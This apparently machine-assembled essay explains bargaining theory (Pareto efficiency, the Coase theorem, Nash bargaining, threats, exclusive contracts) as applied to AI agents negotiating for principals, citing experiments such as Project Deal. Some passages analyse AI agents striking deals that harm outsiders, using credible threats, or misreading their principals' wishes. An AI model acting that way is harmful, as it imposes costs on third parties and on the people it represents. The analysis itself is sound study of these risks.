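# Efficient bargaining between AIs and the interests of those outside the bargain

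## What an efficient bargain is, and whose interests it counts

In economics, a bargain is efficient when no party could do better without another party doing worse. Economists treat this as the mark of a successful negotiation, because the parties have found every available gain. But a bargain can meet this standard however the parties divide the gains, and whatever it does to people who have no part in it. Economists have long known about both limits, but they matter more now because companies and individuals have begun to send AI systems to negotiate for them, and many writers on AI expect such systems to bargain far better than humans do. Two AI systems can strike an efficient deal that is bad for the people who use them, for the people who buy from them, or for people who have never heard of the deal.

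### Agents, principals and deals

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with little supervision on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, including a consumer whose agent shops around and a platform whose agent deals with that consumer. An agent is meant to favour its principal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who hands an agent their banking details and does not want it to donate the money to charity, however good the cause, or to accept a poor price because the other side asked politely.

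The parties to a deal are the agents whose consent it needs, and anyone else it affects is an outsider. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal, and the joint surplus is the parties' total gain over that point. A side payment is a transfer of money or other value that lets the parties divide the surplus as they choose.

A board game that Wyse and colleagues built for language-model agents illustrates all of these. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with 16 chips. Players who reach the far corner score 20 plus 5 for each chip they have left, and those who don't reach it score nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a direct crossing is worth 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. On some boards, Red has the chips to do this alone and Blue does not. The disagreement point is then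 70 for Red and 0 for Blue, and the best joint score is 140, so the joint surplus is 70. But if Red swaps chips with Blue one for one, Red still ends on 70 and gains nothing from the trade. One of the contracts in the experiment allows a side payment, in which one player promises the other up to 20 finishing points. If Blue promises 10, Red ends on 80 and Blue on 60, so both gain.

### Pareto efficiency and the weighted sum

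An outcome is Pareto efficient for a group when no one in the group can gain without someone else in the group losing. The same outcome can therefore be efficient for two people but inefficient for a group that also includes a third. Writers often leave out the words "for a group", and the group is then whoever is bargaining. Clifton specifies the group in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, where a conflict is inefficient if "all of the agents involved in the interaction" prefer some other outcome.

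Efficiency is also a weak requirement. If two parties have 10 to share, an even split is efficient, and so is a split of 9 and 1, or of 10 and 0. A split of 4 and 4 is not, because it leaves 2 unused.

There is a more exact way to see whose interests an efficient bargain takes into account. Write u_A and u_B for the parties' utilities, meaning numbers that measure how well each does by its own lights, and let U be the set of all pairs (u_A, u_B) that they could bring about. Suppose U is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any point on a straight line between two feasible pairs is feasible too). Then for every efficient pair there are weights w_A and w_B, neither of them negative and not both zero, such that the pair maximises

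w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B

over everything in U. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, cite this as a standard textbook result, and it holds for any number of parties.

The reason is geometric. No feasible pair is better for both parties than an efficient pair, so the region of pairs that would be better for both does not overlap U. Both regions are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. The line passes through the efficient pair, and its slope gives the weights. No weight is negative, because a line that sloped upwards would cut into the region of better pairs.

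The result depends on convexity. Suppose the parties have only three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The option (4, 4) is efficient, since switching to either of the others makes someone worse off. But it doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. If the weights add up to 1, it scores 4, while at least one of the lopsided options scores 5 or more. If the parties can also toss a coin, a fair toss between the lopsided options is worth 5 to each on average, so (4, 4) is no longer efficient and the result holds again. Agents that can agree on lotteries therefore have a convex set to bargain over.

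An outsider, H, has a utility too, but the sum for A and B contains no term for it. That is the same as a term with a weight of zero. Che and colleagues show what a zero weight means in a case with two agents and weights of 1 and 0. A whole stretch of outcomes ties for the maximum, and in all but one of them the agent with zero weight could do better at no cost to the other. So H's losses do not count against a deal between A and B, and they do not even break ties. (If A happens to care about H, then H's losses enter through u_A, to the extent that A cares.)

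Some researchers have considered building a machine that maximizes the weighted sum. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who build a machine to act for both, and asks how far a Pareto optimal policy must favour each player's interests over time when their beliefs may differ. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had suggested that two AIs might prefer merging to trading, since a merger avoids some of the haggling and contract enforcement that trade requires. A merged AI would have a weight for each of its makers, depending on their bargaining positions, and none for anyone else.

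### The Coase theorem

An externality is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on an outsider rather than on the parties. The usual example is factory smoke. Economists long recommended taxing the factory, making its owner liable, or moving it, remedies they associated with Arthur Pigou. Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, the people concerned would reach the most valuable arrangement by themselves, whichever side the law favored.

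Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer means paying $3 in compensation. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the herd cut to two, and keeping the third steer means forgoing that money. The third steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the cattle-raiser will keep it only if it brings in more than that. Liability affects who pays whom, and so who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

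Coase never called this a theorem. According to Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, George Stigler named it in a 1966 textbook, and dozens of versions now circulate, many of them inconsistent with each other. In Medema's version, if agents are rational and transaction costs are zero, resources will go to efficient uses however the law first distributes the rights to them. For the *same* use to result under every distribution of rights, it must also be roughly true that people's valuations do not change with their wealth and that nobody is too poor to back a valuation with money. Coase was clear that there is nothing to trade unless somebody first holds an entitlement, meaning a legal or enforced right that settles who must pay whom.

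The example also relies on an unstated assumption that everyone the cattle affect takes part in the bargain. Only two people are affected, and they are neighbours who each know who the other is. "Costless bargaining" covers this assumption, because if finding, informing and dealing with people costs nothing, no one affected has to stay outside. Coase did not think real bargaining was costless. He listed the costs of finding the right people, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the others keep to it, and named smoke that reaches "a vast number of people" as a case where direct government regulation might be the alternative. Medema reports that Coase regarded the costless case as a useful fiction and gave about two-thirds of the article to a different approach that starts from how costly coordination is.

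The theorem therefore guarantees an outcome that is efficient for everyone affected only when all of them take part in the bargaining. Otherwise, it guarantees efficiency only for those who took part.

### A clean project and a dirty one

Two agents, A and B, can build one of two projects, but only by working together. The clean project brings them a joint gain of 10 and leaves H, who lives nearby, unaffected. The dirty project brings them a joint gain of 12 and costs H 8. All figures are in money, and A and B split the gain evenly.

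| Situation | A | B | H | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H has no say: dirty | 6 | 6 | −8 | 4 |
| H can join and pays 3: clean | 6.5 | 6.5 | −3 | 10 |
| H has a right to be left alone: clean | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

If H has no say, A and B choose the dirty project. This is efficient for the two of them, and the clean project is not, because each would get 1 less from it. The total for all three parties is 4, compared with 10 under the clean project. A and B would make the same choice even if they gave H a small weight. If they give themselves a weight of 1 each and H a weight of w, the dirty project scores 12 − 8w and the clean project scores 10, so they choose the dirty project whenever w is below a quarter.

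Now suppose H joins the bargain but has no right to stop anything. A and B need at least 2 to give up the dirty project, and H will pay up to 8 to avoid it. Say they settle on 3. A and B then build the clean project and end with 13 between them instead of 12, while H ends with −3 instead of −8. No further change could help one of the three without hurting another, so the result is efficient for all of them. Yet H is 3 worse off than if A and B had built nothing, because H paid them not to do harm.

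The dirty project is inefficient here because H can pay A and B to switch. If H couldn't pay, the dirty project would be Pareto efficient even for the group of three, since switching to clean would cost A and B 2 and nobody could compensate them. When money can move freely between all three, and leaving aside limits on what H can afford, the weighted sum has a maximum only if the weights are equal. If A's weight were higher than H's, for example, moving another dollar from H to A would always raise the sum. With equal weights the sum is the total, which is higher for the clean project (10) than for the dirty one (4).

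Finally, suppose H holds a right to be left alone. A and B can build the dirty project only if they buy H's consent, which costs at least 8. The dirty project is worth only 2 more to them than the clean one, so they build the clean one and H loses nothing. This is Coase's result that the same project goes ahead whoever holds the entitlement. H would still rather hold the entitlement, because it is worth 3.

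It could easily be worth more than 3. Any payment between 2 and 8 would have worked, and the sum depends partly on what H believes. If the dirty project were worth only 9 to A and B, they would build the clean one anyway, but H might still pay them to if H did not know this. Coase conceded that a cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd to extract a bigger payment, but set such tactics aside as preliminaries with no effect on the long-run outcome. That is fair if the question is how many cattle there will be, but H is concerned only with the payment.

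### Three gaps between "efficient" and "good"

An efficient deal between two AI agents is not necessarily good for everyone, fair, or what the agents' principals wanted. It can lack any one of these qualities and still have the other two.

The deal may ignore the interests of some people it affects, as the choice of the dirty project does. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a case of this kind in the labour market, in which a firm's automation harms others outside the firm. A firm and its own workers can bargain over automation, but their deal cannot correct the harm, which passes from one firm to others. Easier negotiation among the firms would not be enough in the model either, because each firm does best by automating whatever the rest do, so no agreement among all of them would hold.

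How the parties split the total is a separate matter. If H pays 7.9 instead of 3, the three still build the clean project and the total is still 10, but H is hardly better off than with no say at all. Shahidi and colleagues write of markets that "efficiency improvements do not determine the distribution of rents", where rents are roughly what a party gets beyond the minimum it would have accepted. In their example of personalised pricing, an agent that knows a consumer's tastes well can find a closer match, but a firm that learns those tastes can charge that consumer more.

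An agent's scores can also differ from its principal's interests. Suppose A acts for Ann, who lives downwind of the site and would lose 4 from the dirty project, but A's instructions don't cover this. A values the dirty project at 6 and the clean one at 5, while Ann's true values are 2 and 5. A and B reach a deal that is efficient by their own scores but leaves Ann 3 worse off than she could have been. Shahidi and colleagues say this can happen because the principal cannot put all of their preferences into words or because the agent misreads the words it gets. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things a person cares about, so an agent selling a house (price, speed) has an easier job than one buying a house (which involves things such as schools, commute, light and noise). Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the effect to people making mistakes in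 their own purchases, and add that if many agents err in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

Fixing one of these faults does little to fix the others. If A knew where Ann lived, it would insist on the clean project, and H would be spared only by luck. If Ann lived upwind, a perfectly faithful A would build the dirty project.

### Why AI invites the confusion

Two expectations about AI make it easy to assume that an efficient bargain is a good one. One is that AI agents will soon lower the cost of making deals. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents could do the work of using a market (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts, monitoring compliance) at very low cost. Human bargainers settle partly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited only by computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them far in advance, such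 as haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Hadfield and Koh likewise expect agents to remove much of the friction from markets, which would bring the economy closer to the idealised one in which economists can prove that competitive markets are Pareto efficient.

This expectation is reasonable, but the people who hold it tend to qualify it. Shahidi and colleagues write that agents are not guaranteed to make markets more efficient, and they give externalities as one reason: if AI lets people send tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers get more than they can handle. Their title refers mainly to Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist because using markets is costly, though his name also brings the Coase theorem to mind. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper, imagines agents that license every author's work automatically,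 and likens the result to "the very scenario Coase imagined if transaction costs approached zero". Lower transaction costs do make it more likely that the parties to a deal will find their joint gain. But the theorem also assumes that everyone the deal affects takes part in the bargaining, and lower transaction costs may not bring that about.

The other expectation is that much more capable systems, which Shahidi and colleagues expressly set aside, would leave no joint gain unclaimed. Suppose two agents dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A fight is worth 40 to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. Agents who understood this, the argument goes, would never fight. Humans fight anyway, partly because they cannot verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises,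 and AIs may be better at both. Clifton mentions agents that let a counterpart inspect copies of them, and agents that jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 forum post, says more generally that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions.

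Others who work on the problem think this conclusion is too hasty. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict but does not find the usual arguments for it compelling. Even if agents know that some division is better than fighting, they still have to choose one, and each may hold out for the one it likes best. A Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on conflict between AI systems gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. The same agenda proposes ways to make such clashes less damaging to both sides, and says advanced AIs would probably adopt them by default, though not with overwhelming likelihood.

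Both camps are arguing about gains to the agents doing the bargaining. If A and B were as capable as in the most optimistic account, they would more quickly find the extra 2 that the dirty project offers them, and H would still lose 8.

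## How a stronger party takes most of the gain

Unlike an outsider, a party to a bargain can refuse any deal that would leave it worse off than no deal, but this does not guarantee it an equal share. Two agents that have found the most valuable deal open to them still have to divide the proceeds, and efficiency alone does not determine the split. The split depends mostly on what each would have if the talks failed and on how well each bargains.

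### The Nash bargaining solution

Most economic work on this question starts from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) how two rational parties would divide a gain. Nash did not model their offers and counteroffers. He wrote down four conditions that a reasonable answer ought to meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The outcome has to be efficient. Parties in identical positions have to get identical results. It must not matter what units or zero point anyone uses to measure a party's utility. And if some options that the parties would not have chosen disappear, their choice must stay the same. The rule is to look at the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than no deal, and pick the one that maximises

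(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B)

where d_A and d_B are A's and B's payoffs at the disagreement point.

The rule becomes simpler when the parties can make side payments and utility is just money. Call the total they can share S. However they divide it, A's gain and B's gain over the disagreement point add up to S − d_A − d_B, which is the joint surplus. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the joint surplus:

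A's payoff = d_A + ½ · (S − d_A − d_B)

B's payoff = d_B + ½ · (S − d_A − d_B)

Suppose A and B can earn 100 together, and A is the stronger party.

| Without a deal (A, B) | Joint surplus | A gets | B gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| (60, 0) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| (60, −40) | 80 | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, neither party can earn anything alone. In the second, A could earn 60 without B, perhaps by renting out a data centre it owns. In the third, A can also inflict a loss of 40 on B, without losing anything itself, for as long as B refuses to sign. The joint surplus is larger in the third row than in the second because failing to agree would leave the pair worse off in total. A and B each gain 40 by signing, but B's gain only brings it from −40 to 0.

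All three outcomes are efficient, since the parties divide the full 100 each time. The formula also gives A and B equal gains in every row, so all of the inequality comes from their starting positions.

The same formula gives the payment in the earlier example of the clean and dirty projects, where H could pay A and B anything between 2 and 8 to build the clean project. If A and B bargain with H as a single party, the disagreement point is 12 for them and −8 for H, a total of 4. The most the three can have in total is 10, so the joint surplus is 6. Each side gets half of it, which leaves H with −5. H therefore pays 5, midway between the two limits.

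Need can weaken a party too, even when neither side has anything to fall back on. Suppose A values money in proportion to the amount, but B is poor, so the first few dollars matter much more to B than later ones. Let B's utility be the square root of the money B receives. With $100 to divide and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the rule maximises (100 − x) · √x, where x is B's money. The maximum is at x = 33.3. B gets a third instead of half because B is more afraid of ending up with nothing and settles for less to avoid it.

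### Threats and alternatives

A's payoff simplifies to ½ · (S + d_A − d_B), so A gains as much from making B's disagreement payoff one unit worse as from making its own one unit better. Nash analyzed this incentive in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail and then bargains knowing both choices.

A party can gain from making a threat even if carrying it out would hurt that party. Suppose A starts from the second row, with 60 for itself and 0 for B, and finds a way to make B lose 40 while losing 10 itself. The disagreement point moves to (50, −40), and A's share rises from 80 to 95. If B gives in, A doesn't carry out the threat and so doesn't lose the 10. The outcome is still efficient, and an observer who saw only the signed contract would see no sign of the threat except the lopsided terms.

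B has to believe the threat, but once B has refused, A would rather keep its 10 than carry out the threat. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that something binds the parties to carry out their threats. People find that hard to arrange. It might be easier for AI agents that can show a counterpart how they will behave, which Clifton mentions as one way to avoid conflict. That ability would also make a threat as believable as a promise.

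Economists have disputed whether an alternative helps the stronger party as much as the second row suggests. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes income that a party receives during the talks from an offer it can take up only by leaving them for good. If A earns the equivalent of 60 while the talks continue, A can hold out, and 80 to 20 is the right prediction. If A gets the 60 only by leaving, B has no reason to offer more than 60, so the split is 60 to 40. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that people's bargains in a laboratory fitted this second prediction better than they fitted the rule of splitting the difference.

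So the formula can overstate the value of a good alternative. It does not overstate it in the same way when A can keep harming B until B signs, because B suffers that harm during the talks.

This kind of formula also faces a moral objection when it is used as a standard of fairness. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, a pianist and a jazz trumpeter, who have only the same hour free to practise. His method gave the trumpeter more of the evenings, because the trumpeter minded less if both played at once and so had less to lose if they failed to agree. John Rawls answered that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice, because the calculation lacks a morally acceptable starting point. A defender can reply that Nash's rule is a forecast of what rational parties will do, and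 a forecast doesn't have to be fair. That reply is sound, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that the parties deserve what the formula assigns them.

### Efficiency without consent

Nash's parties agree to the result, but *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) shows that an allocation can be efficient even when nobody agrees to anything. Its model mirrors the textbook market economy but has no property rights. People are strictly ranked by strength, and a stronger person can take whatever a weaker one holds. Each person can consume only a limited amount, so the strongest does not take everything. The economy is in "jungle equilibrium" when nobody can get a bundle they like better by taking goods from someone weaker or goods that no one holds.

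Two people divide six fish and six loaves. Each can use at most eight items, and both value a fish twice as much as a loaf. The stronger takes all six fish and two loaves, which leaves four loaves for the weaker. No exchange could now help the weaker person without hurting the stronger, who already has the best eight items. The argument extends to any number of people. The strongest takes the best bundle they can use, so any change to it would make them worse off. The next strongest takes the best of what remains, and so on down the ranking. If each person has a single favourite bundle at their turn, the result is Pareto efficient.

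The model assumes that taking things uses no resources, everyone knows the ranking of strength, the weak cannot band together, and the goods already exist, so nobody has to decide whether to grow food that a stronger neighbour will carry off. Real coercion usually wastes resources on fighting and guarding, and it discourages work. Those are good reasons to expect markets to produce more than force does, but they are separate from the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, a version of which also holds in the jungle. Piccione and Rubinstein treat the ranking of strength as the counterpart of the wealth that people bring to a market, and both efficiency results take the starting inequality as given.

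Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that "a society or an economy can be Pareto-optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." Some people can live in luxury while others nearly starve, he explained, and the economy is still Pareto-optimal if nobody can help the starving without cutting into the pleasures of the rich. He added that letting Nero burn Rome would have been Pareto-optimal if stopping him would have made him feel worse off.

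### A shared machine that comes to favour the better forecaster

In the examples so far, the shares are fixed when the bargain is made. In the machine that Critch's two players build together, the weight on each player's interests can change afterwards. Critch proved that if the players hold different beliefs, a Pareto optimal machine must shift priority towards whichever player better predicted the machine's later observations.

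The result follows from the weighted sum. Before the machine has seen anything, an efficient policy maximises w_A times A's expected utility plus w_B times B's. Each player works out that expectation with their own beliefs, because otherwise the machine would pass up plans that both of them prefer. Now let the machine make an observation, o, to which A had given the probability P_A(o) and B the probability P_B(o). The part of the sum that still depends on the machine's next choice is

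w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[u_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[u_B | o]

where E_A[u_A | o] is the utility that A expects given the observation. The machine behaves from then on as if A's weight were w_A · P_A(o) and B's were w_B · P_B(o). Whoever thought the observation more likely has gained ground on the other.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split is worth 20 to each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The even split is therefore inefficient given their beliefs, because both prefer the second policy, under which Bob gets nothing if the cake turns out to look red.

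In effect the two have made a bet, and a small advantage in prediction adds up over many observations. Suppose the weights start equal, and A puts the chance of some daily event at 60% while B puts it at 40%. If the event happens on eight days out of ten, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11. B may well want to renegotiate by then. But the machine is still maximising a weighted sum, so any change that helps B would hurt A, and A has no reason to agree to one.

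If the owners share the same beliefs, the weights do not change. They may also refuse to build such a machine, or they may guarantee each owner a minimum share and accept that the policy will then be inefficient by their own beliefs. Without that guarantee, an owner with better data and better models can expect to end up with most of the control, even without making threats or bargaining hard.

### When one agent bargains better

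The Nash solution splits the joint surplus in half because it assumes the parties are equally good at bargaining. Economists often relax this assumption by giving A a different fraction. If the disagreement point is (60, 0) and A is skilled enough to take three quarters of the remaining 40, A ends up with 90 and B with 10.

Patience is one source of bargaining strength. In Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ_A for A and by δ_B for B. If A makes the first offer, A's share is (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A · δ_B). With both factors at 0.9, A gets 53%. If B is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, A gets 71%. In the model, B accepts the first offer in both cases, so the parties lose nothing to delay.

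Researchers can test bargaining skill directly by giving people AI agents of different quality. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic ran a classified-ads market in which its Claude models did all the trading for 69 employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack, and nobody could step in once they had started.

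The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later exchanged the goods its agents had traded. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey. In that market, more than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

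In the mixed markets, the people with Opus agents did better, completing about two more deals each. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across all four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, while an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That gap is about twice the estimated $2.45 difference between buyers, probably in part because the two averages cover different items.

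A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the owner and for $65 when an Opus agent did, with the same buyer both times. If the owner would have taken $38 and the buyer would have paid $65, both sales are efficient. The buyer gets the bicycle either way, and the only difference is who keeps the other $27. But when a Haiku agent fails to make a sale that an Opus agent would have made, someone may keep an item that another person values more, which is inefficient as well as bad for the Haiku agent's user.

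The participants did not seem to notice the difference. The survey asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could produce.

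The survey is weaker evidence than the price gaps. With only 28 people, it could easily have missed a real preference for Opus, and the preference it recorded was in that direction. An average near 4 can also come from lopsided ratings that cancel out. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the whole survey. Still, no strong sense of grievance showed up, even though people could see their results from all four markets while they answered.

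The price estimates also have limits. Anthropic points out that only the assignment of models was random, so the estimates could overstate the effect of haggling if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes both models. They were trading with colleagues, and at least one asked for an agent that would not come across as a haggler. Anthropic did not design the market to be especially competitive. A company negotiating with strangers would give its agent different incentives, and the gaps there could be larger or smaller.

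An agent's instructions made less difference than its model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, what the items sold for, or what they paid as buyers. Their items did sell for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

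### Whether later experiments agree

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, also found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions it was given. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Each person also ranked ten books, so that the researchers could check how well the agent knew its principal. Given a pair of books, the agent put them in the same order as the person 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well overall, and where the market fell short, the main cause was their limited knowledge of their principals' tastes.

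Both experiments used only Claude models, so neither could test whether a strong model from one company beats a weaker one from another. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The set-up comes from an economic model with a known theoretical solution, which the researchers used as a benchmark for how rational bargainers would behave.

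Among models from one company, the results agree with Project Deal. Against a seller running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a buyer on the same model took 37.9% of the gain, and a buyer on the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. That difference is small, but swapping which side had the stronger model moved the split by about 17 percentage points.

This pattern does not hold across companies. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' models, the most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller, keeping only 27%, while Google's Gemini kept 48% as a seller and took 67% as a buyer. Liang and Xu say this qualifies Project Deal's findings. On their evidence, a more capable agent reliably increases the total gain, but its user cannot count on a larger share when the other side uses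 a different company's model.

The two lines of research also seem to differ over instructions. Of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu's design could explain, 90% came from how patient each agent was told to be. The difference probably lies in what the instruction does. Participants in Project Deal who asked for hard bargaining were setting a manner. Liang and Xu gave each agent a figure for what delay would cost it, and both sides knew both figures, much as in Rubinstein's theory. A principal can tell an agent to act more patiently than the principal really is, at no expense, and Liang and Xu found this to be the strongest single influence on who gets what. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. (Anthropic itself notes that its result sits awkwardly with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found in 2025 that the way people prompt their agents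 does affect performance.)

The experiments suggest that skill matters within a family of models. Between families, a model's habits as a buyer or seller can matter more than its ability, and a well-chosen instruction can matter more than either. The people choosing a model or writing its instructions are unlikely to know this unless somebody runs similar tests for them, and the firms that negotiate the most have the best reason to pay for such tests. Walmart, for example, already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

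### Whether cheap agents would close the gap

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible gaps between people by whether they have an AI agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A large firm may be ahead on all three. It can train its agents on data that nobody else has, and the better service then attracts more users, who generate more data. The paper cites studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently exploited a weaker consumer agent, although "consistently" looks too strong now that Liang and Xu have tested models from different companies against each other.

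The reply is that agents are getting cheaper, and that for many tasks extra ability may bring less and less, so widely available agents could become "good enough" even while the best ones stay ahead. Consumers mostly do not haggle today, and firms that employ professional buyers already have an advantage over them. An ordinary person with a competent agent could compare offers, negotiate prices and spot deceptive sales practices on a scale that only firms can manage now. Sharp and colleagues think this could be a significant check on corporate power, but they also expect companies to keep selling better agents to those who pay more.

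Liang and Xu's figures give this reply some support. The weakest models in their study accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for middling models and zero for the best. An agent can therefore avoid the worst mistakes without being the best available, and middling models become cheap quickly. But bargaining is partly a contest, so whether an agent is good enough depends on its opponent. While an agent that fills in forms needs no further improvement once it gets every form right, a negotiating agent may get worse terms whenever the other side upgrades, as the 17-point swing between stronger and weaker models of the same family suggests.

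Better bargaining also affects only how the joint surplus is divided. In the second row of the table, where A could earn 60 alone, the split of 80 to 20 already assumes that A and B bargain equally well. If B was getting less than 20, a better agent will bring B up to 20, but under the formula B needs a better disagreement payoff to get more than that.

Cheap agents could also help B by searching widely and perhaps finding another offer. If B could get 30 elsewhere, the disagreement point would be (60, 30), the joint surplus would shrink to 10, and B would end on 35 instead of 20. This may be the larger benefit for consumers who can choose among many sellers, but it does little for someone with only one possible partner. If B can earn nothing except through the project with A, there is no other offer to find. If A can also threaten B with a loss of 40, B will still end on 0, even with an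 equally skilled agent.

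## How a deal between two parties can cost a third

Unlike even the weakest party to a deal, an outsider cannot refuse it. If the deal takes enough from the outsider, both parties can profit even though the three end up with less in total. The dirty project worked this way, though the project itself also produced something for A and B. Two parties can also write a contract that produces nothing new, so their whole profit comes at the outsider's expense.

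### A contract that taxes a newcomer

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton gave the best-known example in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987). The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* work through it with simple numbers. A buyer needs one unit of a good and values it at 1. An incumbent seller can make it for 1/2. Another firm, the entrant, may turn up later with a cost c that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer and the incumbent can sign a contract before then, knowing the range of c but not its value.

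Suppose first that they sign nothing. Half the time c is below 1/2, and the entrant wins the sale at a price of 1/2, because the incumbent would lose money at any lower price. The buyer then gains 1/2. The other half of the time the entrant stays away and the incumbent charges the full 1, earning 1/2 and leaving the buyer with nothing. The buyer and the incumbent therefore expect 1/4 each. The entrant earns 1/2 − c when it sells, which averages 1/4. It sells half the time, so it expects 1/8.

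Now the incumbent offers a contract with a price of 3/4 and damages of 1/2, which the buyer must pay if it buys elsewhere. Buying from the entrant would cost the buyer the entrant's price plus 1/2, so the buyer will switch only if the entrant charges 1/4 or less. An entrant with a cost below 1/4 comes in and charges exactly 1/4, and any other entrant stays out. The expected gains are now:

- Buyer: 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, since the buyer pays 3/4 in total whoever makes the good.
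- Incumbent: a profit of 1/4 on three quarters of occasions and damages of 1/2 on the rest, which comes to 3/16 + 1/8 = 5/16.
- Entrant: 1/4 − c when it sells, which averages 1/8, on a quarter of occasions, which comes to 1/32.

| | Buyer | Incumbent | The pair | Entrant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Contract | 1/4 | 5/16 | 9/16 | 1/32 | 19/32 |

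The pair gains 2/32 and the entrant loses 3/32, so the total surplus falls by 1/32. The pair's gain comes from entrants with costs below 1/4, who still sell but must now charge 1/4 less. The lost 1/32 comes from entrants with costs between 1/4 and 1/2, who would have made the good for less than the incumbent, but the contract keeps them out. The pair loses nothing by this because such an entrant would have charged 1/2, which is also what the incumbent spends to make the good, so the buyer and the incumbent together spend 1/2 either way.

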